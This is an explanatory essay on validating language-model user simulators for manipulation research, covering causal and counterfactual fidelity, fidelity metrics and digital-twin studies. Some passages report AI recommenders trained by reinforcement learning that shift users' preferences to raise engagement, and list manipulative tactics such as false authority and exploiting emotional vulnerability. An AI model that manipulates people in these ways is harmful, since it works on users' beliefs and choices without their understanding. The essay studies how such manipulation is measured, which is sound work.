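# Validating user simulators for manipulation research: causal and counterfactual fidelity

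## User simulators, treatment effects and counterfactuals

A user simulator is a model that predicts what a person would say, believe or choose. Researchers and companies use them in place of human participants, for instance to pilot a survey, test a policy message or compare two versions of a chatbot. Most current simulators are language models that receive a description of a person and produce an answer that person might give.

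*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods used to validate simulators and finds little consensus on what "valid" should mean. Validation is harder still in manipulation research, because some definitions of manipulation compare what a person chose after a message with what the same person would have chosen otherwise. Nobody can observe that other choice. A simulator can estimate it, and causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions, provides the vocabulary for asking precisely when to trust the estimate.

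### How a language model simulates a person

The simplest method is a short persona. The researcher writes a few characteristics into the prompt (age, gender, education, perhaps party), describes a situation, and asks the model how this type of person would respond. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" defines a distribution over users rather than a single user. Suppose the simulated user buys a product in 30 of 100 runs of that prompt. This could mean that 30% of such men would always buy it and the rest never would, or that each man would buy it with a probability of 30%. The researcher can't tell which from the output alone.

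A digital twin is built from one real person's data. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans over 500 questions covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and a set of classic experiments. They held back the experiments and a pricing study, and put the rest of each participant's questions, answer options and answers in the prompt as plain text. The model then answered the held-back questions as that participant. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used two-hour voice interviews with 1,052 adults, each about 6,500 words long. They gave the model each person's interview, either alone or with survey answers. They ran the simulations first with GPT-4o and, in a later revision, with Claude Opus 5.5.

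Park and colleagues identify two ways a model can get from a life-story interview to a survey answer. Sometimes the transcript contains the answer, though in reply to another question. Sometimes the model infers it. For example, a participant who has lived on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work. The transcript contained the answer to about a tenth of the items they scored from the General Social Survey, a long-running American attitude survey, and contained or implied it for about four tenths. For five economic games played for real money, the transcript gave some basis for an inference in only 5.5% of cases. A personal record has plenty of facts and self-descriptions but little evidence of how the person behaves when the incentives or the wording change, which is what a study of influence needs.

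Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on human responses. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on 2.9 million responses from some 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Many designs fall between prompting and training. The baselines in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (2026) include a simulator that retrieves the user's past interactions and puts them in the prompt, another that first infers a persona from the user's history, and a scoring model that adapts to each user with one training step on that user's earlier preferences.

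Simulators' outputs vary as much as their inputs. In survey work, the model picks one of the answer options, and the researcher converts the pick into the survey's numerical code. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also asked the model to state a probability for every option. In conversational work, the output is text. The simulator in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) receives a persona, a record of past behaviour and the current exchange, reasons step by step, and then writes the person's next message in that person's style. Someone then has to code the text to determine what the person decided. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes a useful distinction between communicative fidelity and decision fidelity. Communicative fidelity is how closely the simulated customer's turns resemble human turns in features such as length and politeness. Decision fidelity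 is how closely simulated customers match the decision states that real customers with the same history reach. A simulator could have high communicative fidelity and low decision fidelity.

### Potential outcomes and effects

Ana is buying a washing machine online and has not decided whether to add an extended warranty. The shop shows her either a neutral description of the warranty's price and cover or a message that the offer ends in ten minutes. The variable A is 0 if she sees the neutral description and 1 if she sees the ten-minute message, and Y is 1 if she buys the warranty and 0 if she does not.

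Following Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin, statisticians describe Ana's situation with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what she would do if she saw the ten-minute message, and Y(0) is what she would do if she saw the neutral description. Only one of them is observed. If the shop shows the message, the observed outcome Y equals Y(1), and Y(0) stays unknown. Consistency is the assumption that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the condition that occurred.

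The individual effect of the message on Ana is the difference

Y(1) − Y(0).

The individual effect is 1 if the message makes Ana buy, −1 if it puts her off, and 0 if she would do the same either way. The definition also applies to beliefs. If Y is Ana's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the machine will break within five years, the individual effect is the number of points by which the message moves that estimate. The definition also includes the baseline condition, so the same message might have a quite different effect when compared with a page that never mentions a warranty.

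Showing Ana the other page afterwards does not recover the missing outcome, because she has already seen the offer. Toubia and colleagues repeated their experiments with the same participants some weeks later, but kept everyone in their original condition. Their design measures how consistently people answer, and includes no direct observation of what a participant would have done in the other condition.

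Suppose that 100 undecided customers share Ana's recorded characteristics and that we know both potential outcomes for each of them, which no shop could.

| Customers | Buys after neutral description | Buys after ten-minute message | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | yes | 0 |
| 16 | no | yes | +1 |
| 4 | yes | no | −1 |
| 64 | no | no | 0 |

After the neutral description 20 of them buy, and after the ten-minute message 32 do. The subgroup effect, which the literature also calls the conditional average treatment effect, is the mean of the individual effects among people with the same characteristics L:

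E[Y(1) − Y(0) | L].

Here it is (16 − 4)/100, or 12 percentage points. No customer in the table has an individual effect of 12 points, and Ana could be in any of the four rows.

Suppose undecided customers make up a third of the shop's visitors. The other two thirds have mostly made up their minds, and the message raises their purchase rate only from 50% to 53%. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean effect over everyone, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It equals the average of the subgroup effects weighted by group size, which here is (1/3 × 12) + (2/3 × 3) = 6 percentage points.

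### Why random assignment identifies the average

The shop sees only one outcome per customer, so it cannot compute the effect on any individual. It can still estimate the average effect if it randomly assigns what each customer sees.

Without random assignment, comparing purchase rates can mislead. If the shop's software shows the ten-minute message only to customers who hesitate, and the neutral description to the rest, its records will show purchases by 32% of those who saw the message and 50% of those who did not. The message then appears to lower the purchase rate by 18 percentage points, although it raises purchases in both groups. The comparison mixes the effect of the message with existing differences between the customers who saw it and those who did not, which statisticians call confounding.

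If a coin toss picks the text instead, the toss has no connection with how inclined a customer is to buy. In symbols, A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1). The argument then takes two steps:

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] = E[Y(1)].

The first equality is consistency. The second holds because a randomly chosen group has, in expectation, the same mean potential outcome as the whole population. The same reasoning gives E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(0)], and subtracting yields

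E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = ATE.

In the example, 46% of the customers randomly shown the message buy, against 40% of the others, and the difference is the 6 points computed above (up to sampling error). The experimenter never needs both outcomes for the same customer, because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. The same comparison within a group that shares the characteristics L gives the subgroup effect, but no more detail than that. For customers like Ana, the experimenter would learn the figures of 20 and 32 but not the four rows behind them.

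A simulator can put the same persona through both pages, so it seems to escape this restriction, which is a large part of its appeal. But both results are model outputs, and only evidence from people can show that the difference between them resembles anyone's individual effect.

### Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

A researcher can put three different questions about Ana to a simulator. They sound alike, and the right answers differ.

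**What will Ana answer?** This is a prediction question. The answer is P(Y = 1 | A, L), the chance of a purchase given the text she saw and what the record says about her, while the shop keeps its habit of showing the message to people who hesitate. A model trained on the shop's records with no information about who hesitated would forecast 32% for customers who saw the message and 50% for the others. Both forecasts would be right on new records from the same shop. The measure of success is response fidelity, which is how closely simulated answers match human answers within a condition. Li and Ji (2026) call it statistical realism in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*.

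**What would Ana do if the shop showed her the message?** This is an intervention question. The answer is P(Y(1) = 1 | L), the probability that Y = 1 given L if somebody sets A to 1, whatever the shop would normally have done. The model trained on the shop's records would wrongly predict that dropping the message increases warranty sales, when in fact sales would fall. To estimate an effect with a simulator, researchers usually ask the intervention question once per condition and subtract. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did this for 70 survey experiments, using a language model to simulate how samples of Americans would respond to each condition and then comparing the simulated responses. Causal fidelity is how closely such simulated differences match the differences that the conditions cause in people.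 Li and Ji insist that responses and effects are distinct targets, and that evidence that a simulator gets one right does not show that it gets the other right.

**Ana saw the message and bought the warranty. Would she have bought it without the message?** This is the counterfactual question, and it uses a fact that the intervention question leaves out. In symbols it asks for

P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1, L).

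In the table, 20 of 100 customers like Ana would buy after the neutral description, so the best estimate for her is 20% before she sees the message. Once she has seen the message and bought, her purchase shows that she is one of the 32 customers in the first two rows. Sixteen of those would also have bought after the neutral description, so the estimate rises to 50%.

Counterfactual reasoning has three steps, which Judea Pearl's work on causal models made standard: update the picture of the person using what happened, change the condition in the model, and work out the result from the updated picture. A fresh run of the simulator on the neutral page skips the first step, so its result answers the intervention question even when the researcher reports it as a counterfactual. To get a counterfactual result, the researcher has to give the simulator the information that Ana saw the message and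 bought. Counterfactual fidelity is how accurately the simulator then predicts what she would have done on the neutral page, given what she did.

A simulator can meet one of the three standards and fail another. The model built on the shop's records predicts well but gets the sign of the effect wrong. A simulator could also reproduce the 20% and 32% figures exactly, and therefore the correct subgroup effect, but divide the customers among the four rows in the wrong proportions. Its answer about Ana's purchase would then be wrong.

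This section examines the thesis that anyone who uses a user simulator to judge whether a message manipulated a person must validate the changes the simulator predicts between conditions, person by person where possible. Under this thesis, matching human answers or averages is not enough alone.

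## Why a definition of manipulation needs a prediction about one person

A researcher's definition of manipulation determines whether she needs a simulator that predicts individual effects. Some definitions concern the influencer's conduct, such as lying or hiding a purpose. Others require comparing a person's beliefs, preferences or welfare with what they would have been without the influence. That comparison requires a model of how that person would have reasoned or developed in circumstances that never arose.

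### Exploiting limited attention, memory and reasoning

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, argues that to understand manipulation we need to know how people depart from perfect rationality. One case he considers is a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. The advertisement relies on guests paying attention to the headline price. Economists call such limits on attention, memory and reasoning bounded rationality.

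Relying on a mental shortcut isn't enough to define manipulation, though. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that people often accept testimony at face value because they trust the source, which bypasses deliberation without being manipulative. Charm and peer pressure can manipulate people without bypassing their reason. A workable definition therefore needs another criterion, and one candidate from economics is that the exploited person ends up worse off than she would otherwise have been.

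*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical model. A platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price. A high-quality product is worth 1 to her and a low-quality product 0, and she learns about quality by using what she buys. Only low-quality products produce bad news, and they all do eventually, but some are "glossy", with attractive features or delayed costs that mask the bad news for a while. An example is a mobile game that lets players win early and asks for money later. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ.

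The user draws sensible conclusions from her own experience. Suppose that half of all products are high quality, that half of the low-quality ones are glossy, and that gloss never wears off. If she has used a product for a long time without bad news, she can rule out the quarter of products that are low quality and not glossy. Two thirds of the rest are high quality, so she believes the product has a 2/3 chance of being high quality and would pay up to 2/3, its expected quality. The platform knows from similar customers' behavior that this product is glossy and therefore, in the model, worth nothing. Her only mistake is that she does not realize the platform has this information, so she learns nothing from its choice to offer her this product.

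*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, the economists' 2023 working paper, tests whether the platform's information harms her by comparing her expected welfare when the platform knows which products are glossy with her expected welfare when it knows no more than she does. The difference combines two opposing effects. The platform can use its information to guide her towards better products (the helpfulness effect) or to offer her glossy, low-quality products ahead of others (the manipulation effect). She gains if gloss fades quickly, because the helpfulness effect dominates, but she loses if gloss lasts. A larger range of products then increases her loss, because the platform has more glossy items to choose from.

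The result depends heavily on the assumed user. Acemoglu and colleagues note in a 2024 manuscript of the paper that a fully rational user could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would then be unable to use its extra information. The same platform with the same data can therefore manipulate only some kinds of user. However, the model compares expected welfare before the user has bought anything, so it can be used to judge a platform's practice but not to determine what happened to a particular customer.

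### Measuring shifts in preference

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products a user sees. It can increase engagement by learning what users like, or by changing their preferences to favor what is easy to supply. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that designers estimate such preference changes before deploying a system and penalize the system for causing them.

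The method starts with a learned model of preferences. It represents a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and the item she chooses as a vector x_t, and models her engagement as their dot product, u_t·x_t. In the experiments, both vectors are directions on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the item matches her preferences exactly and −1 when it is the opposite of what she likes.

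A company never observes users' preferences, only the slates (lists of items) it showed them and the items they chose. Carroll and colleagues assume a choice rule under which users are more likely to pick items that match their preferences. They train a neural network on past slates and choices to output a probability distribution over a user's next preferences. The choice rule converts this distribution into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network to fit the recorded choices. To simulate a new recommender, they take a slate from it, draw a choice from the model, add both to the user's history, and repeat.

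Carroll and colleagues then compare the predicted preferences with paths they call "safe shifts". They try two. The first holds the user's initial preferences fixed. The second is the path her preferences would have taken if the recommender had shown her random items, which they treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

They then measure the distance between the preferences that a recommender policy π produces and the safe ones:

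D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t^π − x_t·u_t^safe].

The formula takes the items the user chose under the recommender and computes how much less they would have appealed to her with her baseline preferences. Suppose a user starts at 130° on the circle and the recommender moves her to 270°, where she picks an item also at 270°. Her engagement is 1. With her initial preferences, it would have been cos 140°, or −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance.

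Carroll and colleagues trained two types of recommender. The myopic type maximizes immediate engagement. The other type uses reinforcement learning (RL), which learns from rewards by trial and error, to maximize long-term engagement. They trained each type with and without a penalty for departing from the two baselines. The scores below are total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories and evaluated under three sets of preferences.

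| Recommender | Preferences the user now has | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The RL recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had no overall appeal under users' initial preferences, scoring −0.08. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised that score to 6.21.

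The "real" users in this experiment were also simulated, because Carroll and colleagues needed users' true preferences to score their method, and nobody has that information about people. They adapted an economic theory in which people's preferences drift towards those they expect to be convenient. The simulated users had different initial preferences but shared the same value (0.9) for the parameter that governs how readily preferences change. The researchers also built in two regions of the circle where users choose more predictably, which gave the recommenders an incentive to push users there. The experiment shows that the method can detect manipulation of this designed kind, but not that people's preferences change as the theory assumes.

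Even with these simulated users, the learned model made errors that could change a verdict. The scores in the table use the users' true dynamics. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same unpenalized RL recommender with the learned model, they got 1.28 instead of −0.08 under initial preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 under the random recommender. The penalized recommender still scored higher, so a designer choosing between the two would have chosen correctly. But an auditor who flags any negative score would have wrongly cleared the unpenalized one.

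### Forecasting a future and reconstructing a past

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues distinguish two tasks for such a model. Future preference estimation predicts how a user's preferences would develop from today under a new recommender. Counterfactual preference estimation estimates what her preferences would have been if that recommender had been running since her first visit.

The forecast and the counterfactual estimate can give very different answers because the old recommender has already changed the user's preferences. Say Ana has used a video site for a year, and its recommender has moved her from cookery to conspiracy theories. A forecast of her preferences under random recommendations starts from her current taste for conspiracy videos. If such tastes are persistent, the forecast will show her still watching them next year, and the old recommender will look harmless by comparison.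 The counterfactual estimate instead starts from her preferences before she used the site, when she liked cookery.

Nobody recorded Ana's initial preferences, so the method has to infer them. One network estimates them from her later choices, and a second uses this estimate to simulate her path under the other recommender. This is the standard order of counterfactual reasoning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method loses some information, because the networks recover only her initial preferences and not the rest of her internal state, such as what she expected to see next. In their experiments, the random recommender always offers the same mix of items, so they trained a network to output the counterfactual preferences directly, without simulating the choices one at a time.

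The counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts. Carroll and colleagues could check this because they could run the same simulated user through both recommenders from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real user.

### The argument in premises

Both models lead towards the view that a simulator used to judge manipulation has to be right about individuals. Written out, the argument is:

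1. To decide whether a message manipulated a person, one must compare her state after the message with the state that she would have been in under a baseline condition.
2. Only one of these two states is observable.
3. People differ in how much the same message changes them.
4. Therefore, a simulator of the average person will give wrong verdicts about some individuals.

In a version of the online shop example with new numbers, half of the customers are like Ana and half are like Ben. Compared with a neutral description, the ten-minute message raises Ana's chance of buying the warranty by 0.4 and has no effect on Ben's. An individual effect can be a fraction because each decision here also varies with passing circumstances, such as how tired the customer is. A regulator counts an effect of 0.3 or more as manipulation.

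A simulator of the average customer predicts 0.2 for both Ana and Ben. That is the right average, so the simulator would pass any test against the average treatment effect. But at a threshold of 0.3, the regulator flags neither case and misses Ana. If she lowers the threshold to 0.1, she flags Ana but also Ben, whom the message did not affect. No threshold gives the right answer for both customers, because the simulator predicts the same number for each.

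### Definitions that do without the comparison

The first premise is the most open to dispute, since many definitions of manipulation do not compare two states of a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it by process, as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, sorts manipulation by tactic, such as invoking false authority, exploiting emotional vulnerability and pretending to concede a point to lower the user's guard. Someone reading a transcript can often recognize a false claim of authority without knowing whether the user believed it.

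*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and finds four recurring elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A researcher establishes an incentive by examining what the system's training rewards. Intent involves a counterfactual about the system. One test discussed in the paper is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. Covertness depends on what the person understands about the attempt to influence her. Only harm leads directly to a comparison of her outcomes, since on one account cited in the paper, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

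These definitions lead to different conclusions from an effect-based one. If the ten-minute deadline is false, the shop used a manipulative tactic on Ben as much as on Ana, although it changed nothing for Ben. A regulator who wants to ban false deadlines needs to know only that the shop uses them. The first premise holds instead for claims that a message changed what a particular person believed or chose. Some process definitions also rely on such claims. *CogManip* describes manipulation as influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's rational deliberation, and whether the message did that to Ana depends on how she would have deliberated without it.

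Someone auditing a whole recommender can often compare populations without tracking individuals, but not with a measure like Carroll and Dragan's distance. Suppose half of a site's users start at 0° on the preference circle and the other half at 180°, and a recommender makes the two groups swap places. The share of users with each preference stays the same, so population statistics show no change. But every user now chooses the exact opposite of what she used to like, and the distance from initial preferences is 2 at every step, the largest possible value. To compute that distance, the auditor has to link each user's preferences under the recommender with the same user's baseline preferences.

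### Testing the other premises

Whether the second premise is true depends on the baseline. If the baseline is Ana's initial state, a researcher can observe the change by asking her before and after the conversation how likely she thinks the washing machine is to break. But people change without being manipulated, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, and many changes are good, for instance when a news feed keeps a reader informed. Ana's answer might change because she remembered a neighbour's broken machine during the conversation. To isolate the message's effect, the researcher needs to know what Ana would have answered without the message, but can't observe this. Experiments need strong assumptions to identify that effect for one person.

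The third premise is an empirical claim, and neither of the two models above supports it with data. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper is theoretical, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues gave all their simulated users the same flexibility. The premise is still plausible. Personalized persuasion would have little point if everyone responded alike, and *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) argues that a user's susceptibility depends on beliefs and emotions that change during the conversation.

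However, variation between customers produces wrong verdicts only when individual effects fall on both sides of the threshold. If the message raised every customer's chance of buying by between 0.35 and 0.5, a simulator of the average customer would be right about all of them at a threshold of 0.3. Even when effects fall on both sides, the simulator may not need a perfect model of each person. Accurate subgroup effects could be enough if the shop's records contain the characteristic that separates Ana from Ben (perhaps she always shops in a hurry). The platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model exploits its users with this kind of information, which it gets from other people with similar characteristics.

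If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it applies only to simulators of the average person. A simulator of individuals could still do worse. One that predicted 0.1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben would get both verdicts wrong, whereas the average simulator got only Ana's wrong. This risk is practical, because language models' predictions of people's belief shifts in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) correlated only moderately with the actual shifts (r of about 0.3 to 0.5) and were systematically biased in size. The argument therefore supports validating simulators against individual effects, but it gives no reason to trust a simulator merely because its predictions differ from person to person.

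### Choosing a baseline is a normative decision

Even with a perfect simulator, someone would still have to choose which two conditions to compare. Suppose Ben has a 40% chance of buying the warranty whether he reads the ten-minute message or a neutral description. Compared with the neutral description, the message has no effect on him. If the shop never mentioned the warranty, there might be a 5% chance that he would ask for one. Against that baseline, the message's effect would be 0.35, which is over the regulator's threshold of 0.3. Both figures could be accurate. Which one bears on manipulation depends on what the shop owed its customers, and data about customers cannot settle that.

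Comparing a recommender with its absence raises the same difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether "absence" means random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They also ask what should follow if users would have become more polarized without the system. The distance formula would penalize a recommender that kept a user moderate if random items would have made her an extremist, because the formula treats the extreme preferences as the safe ones.

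Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the random baseline for a related reason. They think that penalizing the wrong kind of preference shift is promising, but that random recommendations are a poor guide to which shifts are wrong. Some users welcome the changes that a recommender causes. Causal analysis alone can't distinguish these from unwelcome changes, they argue, because doing so requires knowing the user's meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed his taste would have shifted his preferences with his approval.

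They are right that an effect does not by itself determine how we should evaluate it, but their alternative also needs causal predictions. They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing an item, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance, if it understood how the recommendation would change that user's preferences. To ask Ana for consent, the recommender must predict how her own preferences would change. If it predicts the change for the average user instead, she consents to something that may not happen to her.

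Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin consider them more stable than ordinary preferences, but concede that a recommender might change them first, which would make later shifts in ordinary preferences look legitimate. If Ana says after a year on the site that she is glad to have discovered conspiracy videos, the recommender may have produced that approval. An auditor would want to know whether she would have approved had she never used the site, which is another unobservable state of one person. Measuring what someone endorses on reflection is therefore separate from measuring how much a message changed her.

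### Large effects can be legitimate

Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue against counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Their example is a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, which exists to change what students believe and can do. They add that a person can meaningfully consent to being influenced, for instance by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. The online shop could also have a large effect by honest means. If it truthfully told Ana that one in three of these machines breaks within five years, her chance of buying the warranty might rise by 0.6, which is more than the effect of the ten-minute deadline and twice the regulator's threshold of 0.3.

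The two messages differ in the means they use, and perhaps in whether Ana would endorse her decision if she understood how she came to make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a common distinction along these lines. Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs, while manipulation works without their full awareness or understanding. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation in practice. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, whereas Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works.

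Sunstein separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong, and allows that a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk might be doing something good. On that view, an accurate estimate of a tactic's effect on one person, even with proof that the tactic was manipulative, does not settle whether using it was wrong. An effect-based case still needs that estimate, because a regulator who claims that the false deadline made Ana buy has to show that she would probably not have bought without it.

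## Matching human answers: distributional metrics and digital twins

A regulator who uses a simulator to fill in Ana's missing outcome needs a reason to trust it. Developers often point to its response fidelity, which is how closely its answers match human ones within a condition. But closeness has several definitions, and a simulator can score perfectly on one and as badly as possible on another.

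### Four customers, three bad simulators

Four customers estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that a washing machine will break within five years. Ana answers 20, Ben 40, Carla 60 and Dan 80. A simulator predicts 80, 60, 40 and 20, in the same order. In the formulas below, y_i is person i's answer, ŷ_i is the simulator's answer for person i, and n is the number of people.

Several common metrics compare the simulated and human answers as two groups, regardless of who gave which answer. The simplest is the difference in means, mean(ŷ) − mean(y). Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation of the human answers to compare questions with different scales. Both means here are 50, so the difference is 0. The ratio of standard deviations, s(ŷ)/s(y), measures whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. It is 1 here, and a value below 1 would mean the simulated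 people were too alike. Neither metric measures the shape of the distribution, such as whether opinion splits into two camps.

Total variation compares the share of people who give each answer. If p(k) is the share of real people who answer k and q(k) is the share of simulated people who do, then

TV = ½ Σ_k |p(k) − q(k)|.

Total variation is the fraction of simulated answers that would have to change to reproduce the human distribution. It ignores how far the simulated answers are from the human ones, so a simulator that answered 21, 41, 61 and 81 would have a total variation of 1, the maximum, even though every answer was off by at most a point.

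Kullback-Leibler divergence penalizes a simulator for giving little probability to answers that people do give:

KL = Σ_k p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)).

It ignores distance too, and it becomes infinite as soon as one person gives an answer that the simulator never produces.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, does take distance into account. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated answers to turn them into the human ones. With equal numbers of real and simulated people, one sorts both lists and averages the gaps:

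W = (1/n) Σ |y_(i) − ŷ_(i)|,

where the subscript (i) means the i-th smallest answer. The simulator that was one point out everywhere gets a distance of 1. The one that reversed the customers gets 0, because its list contains the same four numbers as the human list. Its total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence are 0 for the same reason.

Other metrics match each simulated answer to its person. The mean absolute error,

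MAE = (1/n) Σ |y_i − ŷ_i|,

is (60 + 20 + 20 + 60)/4 = 40 points. It can never be smaller than the Wasserstein distance, which uses the best possible pairing of simulated and human answers. The gap between the two, here 40 points, is the error that comes from giving the right answers to the wrong people. The correlation across persons measures whether people with higher answers also get higher simulated answers. Here it is −1. Correlation ignores any error that shifts or stretches all the answers together.

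Many papers convert the mean absolute error (MAE) into an accuracy score, 1 − MAE/range, where the range is the scale's maximum minus its minimum. On a yes/no question, this score is the share of matching answers. Two more simulators show how the metrics can disagree.

| Metric | Reversed: 80, 60, 40, 20 | Constant: 50, 50, 50, 50 | Shifted: 40, 60, 80, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 | 0 | 20 |
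| Ratio of standard deviations | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean absolute error | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation across persons | −1 | undefined | 1 |

The constant simulator uses no information about individual customers, yet it is as accurate as the one that ranks all four correctly. In practice, a model fine-tuned by Park and colleagues came closer to participants' choices in economic games than any of their prompted simulations did (an error of 0.24, against 0.27 to 0.29). The fine-tuned model did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

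The reversed simulator is the dangerous one for a verdict about Ana. Suppose a message about the machine raises her estimate of the risk from 20 to 60. An auditor who took her baseline from the reversed simulator would start at 80 and conclude that the message lowered her estimate by 20 points. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point with a thought experiment. If a set of simulated answers reproduces both the human distribution and the average treatment effect, reassigning the answers to people at random preserves both matches but removes all the information about individuals.

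### Dividing by a person's own consistency

People don't always repeat their own answers, so it would be unfair to expect a simulator to match every one. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions again, usually after a couple of weeks, and divide the simulator's accuracy by the participants' accuracy in reproducing themselves:

normalized accuracy = accuracy of the simulator / test-retest accuracy.

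In the Twin-2K-500 data, Toubia and colleagues found a test-retest accuracy of 81.7%. Their digital twins scored 71.7%, for a normalized accuracy of about 88% (71.7/81.7).

A simulator can achieve high normalized accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by participants' retest consistency, with very little information about individuals. In Park and colleagues' survey data, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers when retested. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody was right 59.3% of the time, a normalized accuracy of 75%. The best prompted simulation was right 72.8% of the time, a normalized accuracy of 92%. Its gain over the most common answer was 13.5 points, or two thirds of the 20.2 points between that baseline and the retest figure.

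A simulator can also exceed the retest figure, so that figure is not a true ceiling. Someone who answers "yes" with probability 0.8 on each occasion gives the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulator that always predicted "yes" for her would be right 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 118% (0.8 / 0.68).

### From groups to individuals

The first influential standard for language-model simulation was algorithmic fidelity, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed in *Out of One, Many* (2022). It describes how well a model reproduces the attitudes of distinct groups in the population when given backstories that match the demographic data of real survey participants. They called the results "silicon samples". They assumed that a language model contains many distributions of answers, because its training text comes from many kinds of people, and that the right backstory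 selects the distribution that belongs to a particular group. Argyle and colleagues wrote that this does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual.

Researchers make that stronger claim for digital twins, and they can test it with two large datasets that match each twin with its human original. Park and colleagues scored their twins on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, after removing 27 that overlapped with their interview. Twins prompted with only demographic facts got 60.4% right, barely more than always choosing the most common answer would. Twins given a paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better (59.7%). The two-hour interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, answers to other survey questions raised it to 69.3%, and the two together raised it to 72.8%. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the interview, accuracy was still 67.1%.

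The extra information did not improve predictions of behavior. In the five economic games, the error was 0.27 for the demographic prompt and 0.29 for the interview and survey combined, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assigning everyone the average choice gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so their behavior had a stable component that the simulations did not capture.

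### The Columbia mega-study

Both datasets relied largely on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in a language model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on new material. The team, almost all at Columbia University, included several of the dataset's creators. They invited the original participants back for 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and preregistered the outcomes and the basic performance measures. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and political donations. 1,784 people took part, many in several studies.

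Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then had this digital twin take the survey that the person had completed, with the same randomly assigned question versions. They compared the twins with personas containing only 14 demographic facts, an "empty" persona containing nothing about the person, and random answers.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across persons |
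|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is about what someone would score by always guessing the midpoint of a scale if human answers were spread evenly over it (0.75). The full twins' advantage over the demographic personas was not statistically significant. The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by 0.35 human standard deviations per outcome, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error of a survey of about ten people.

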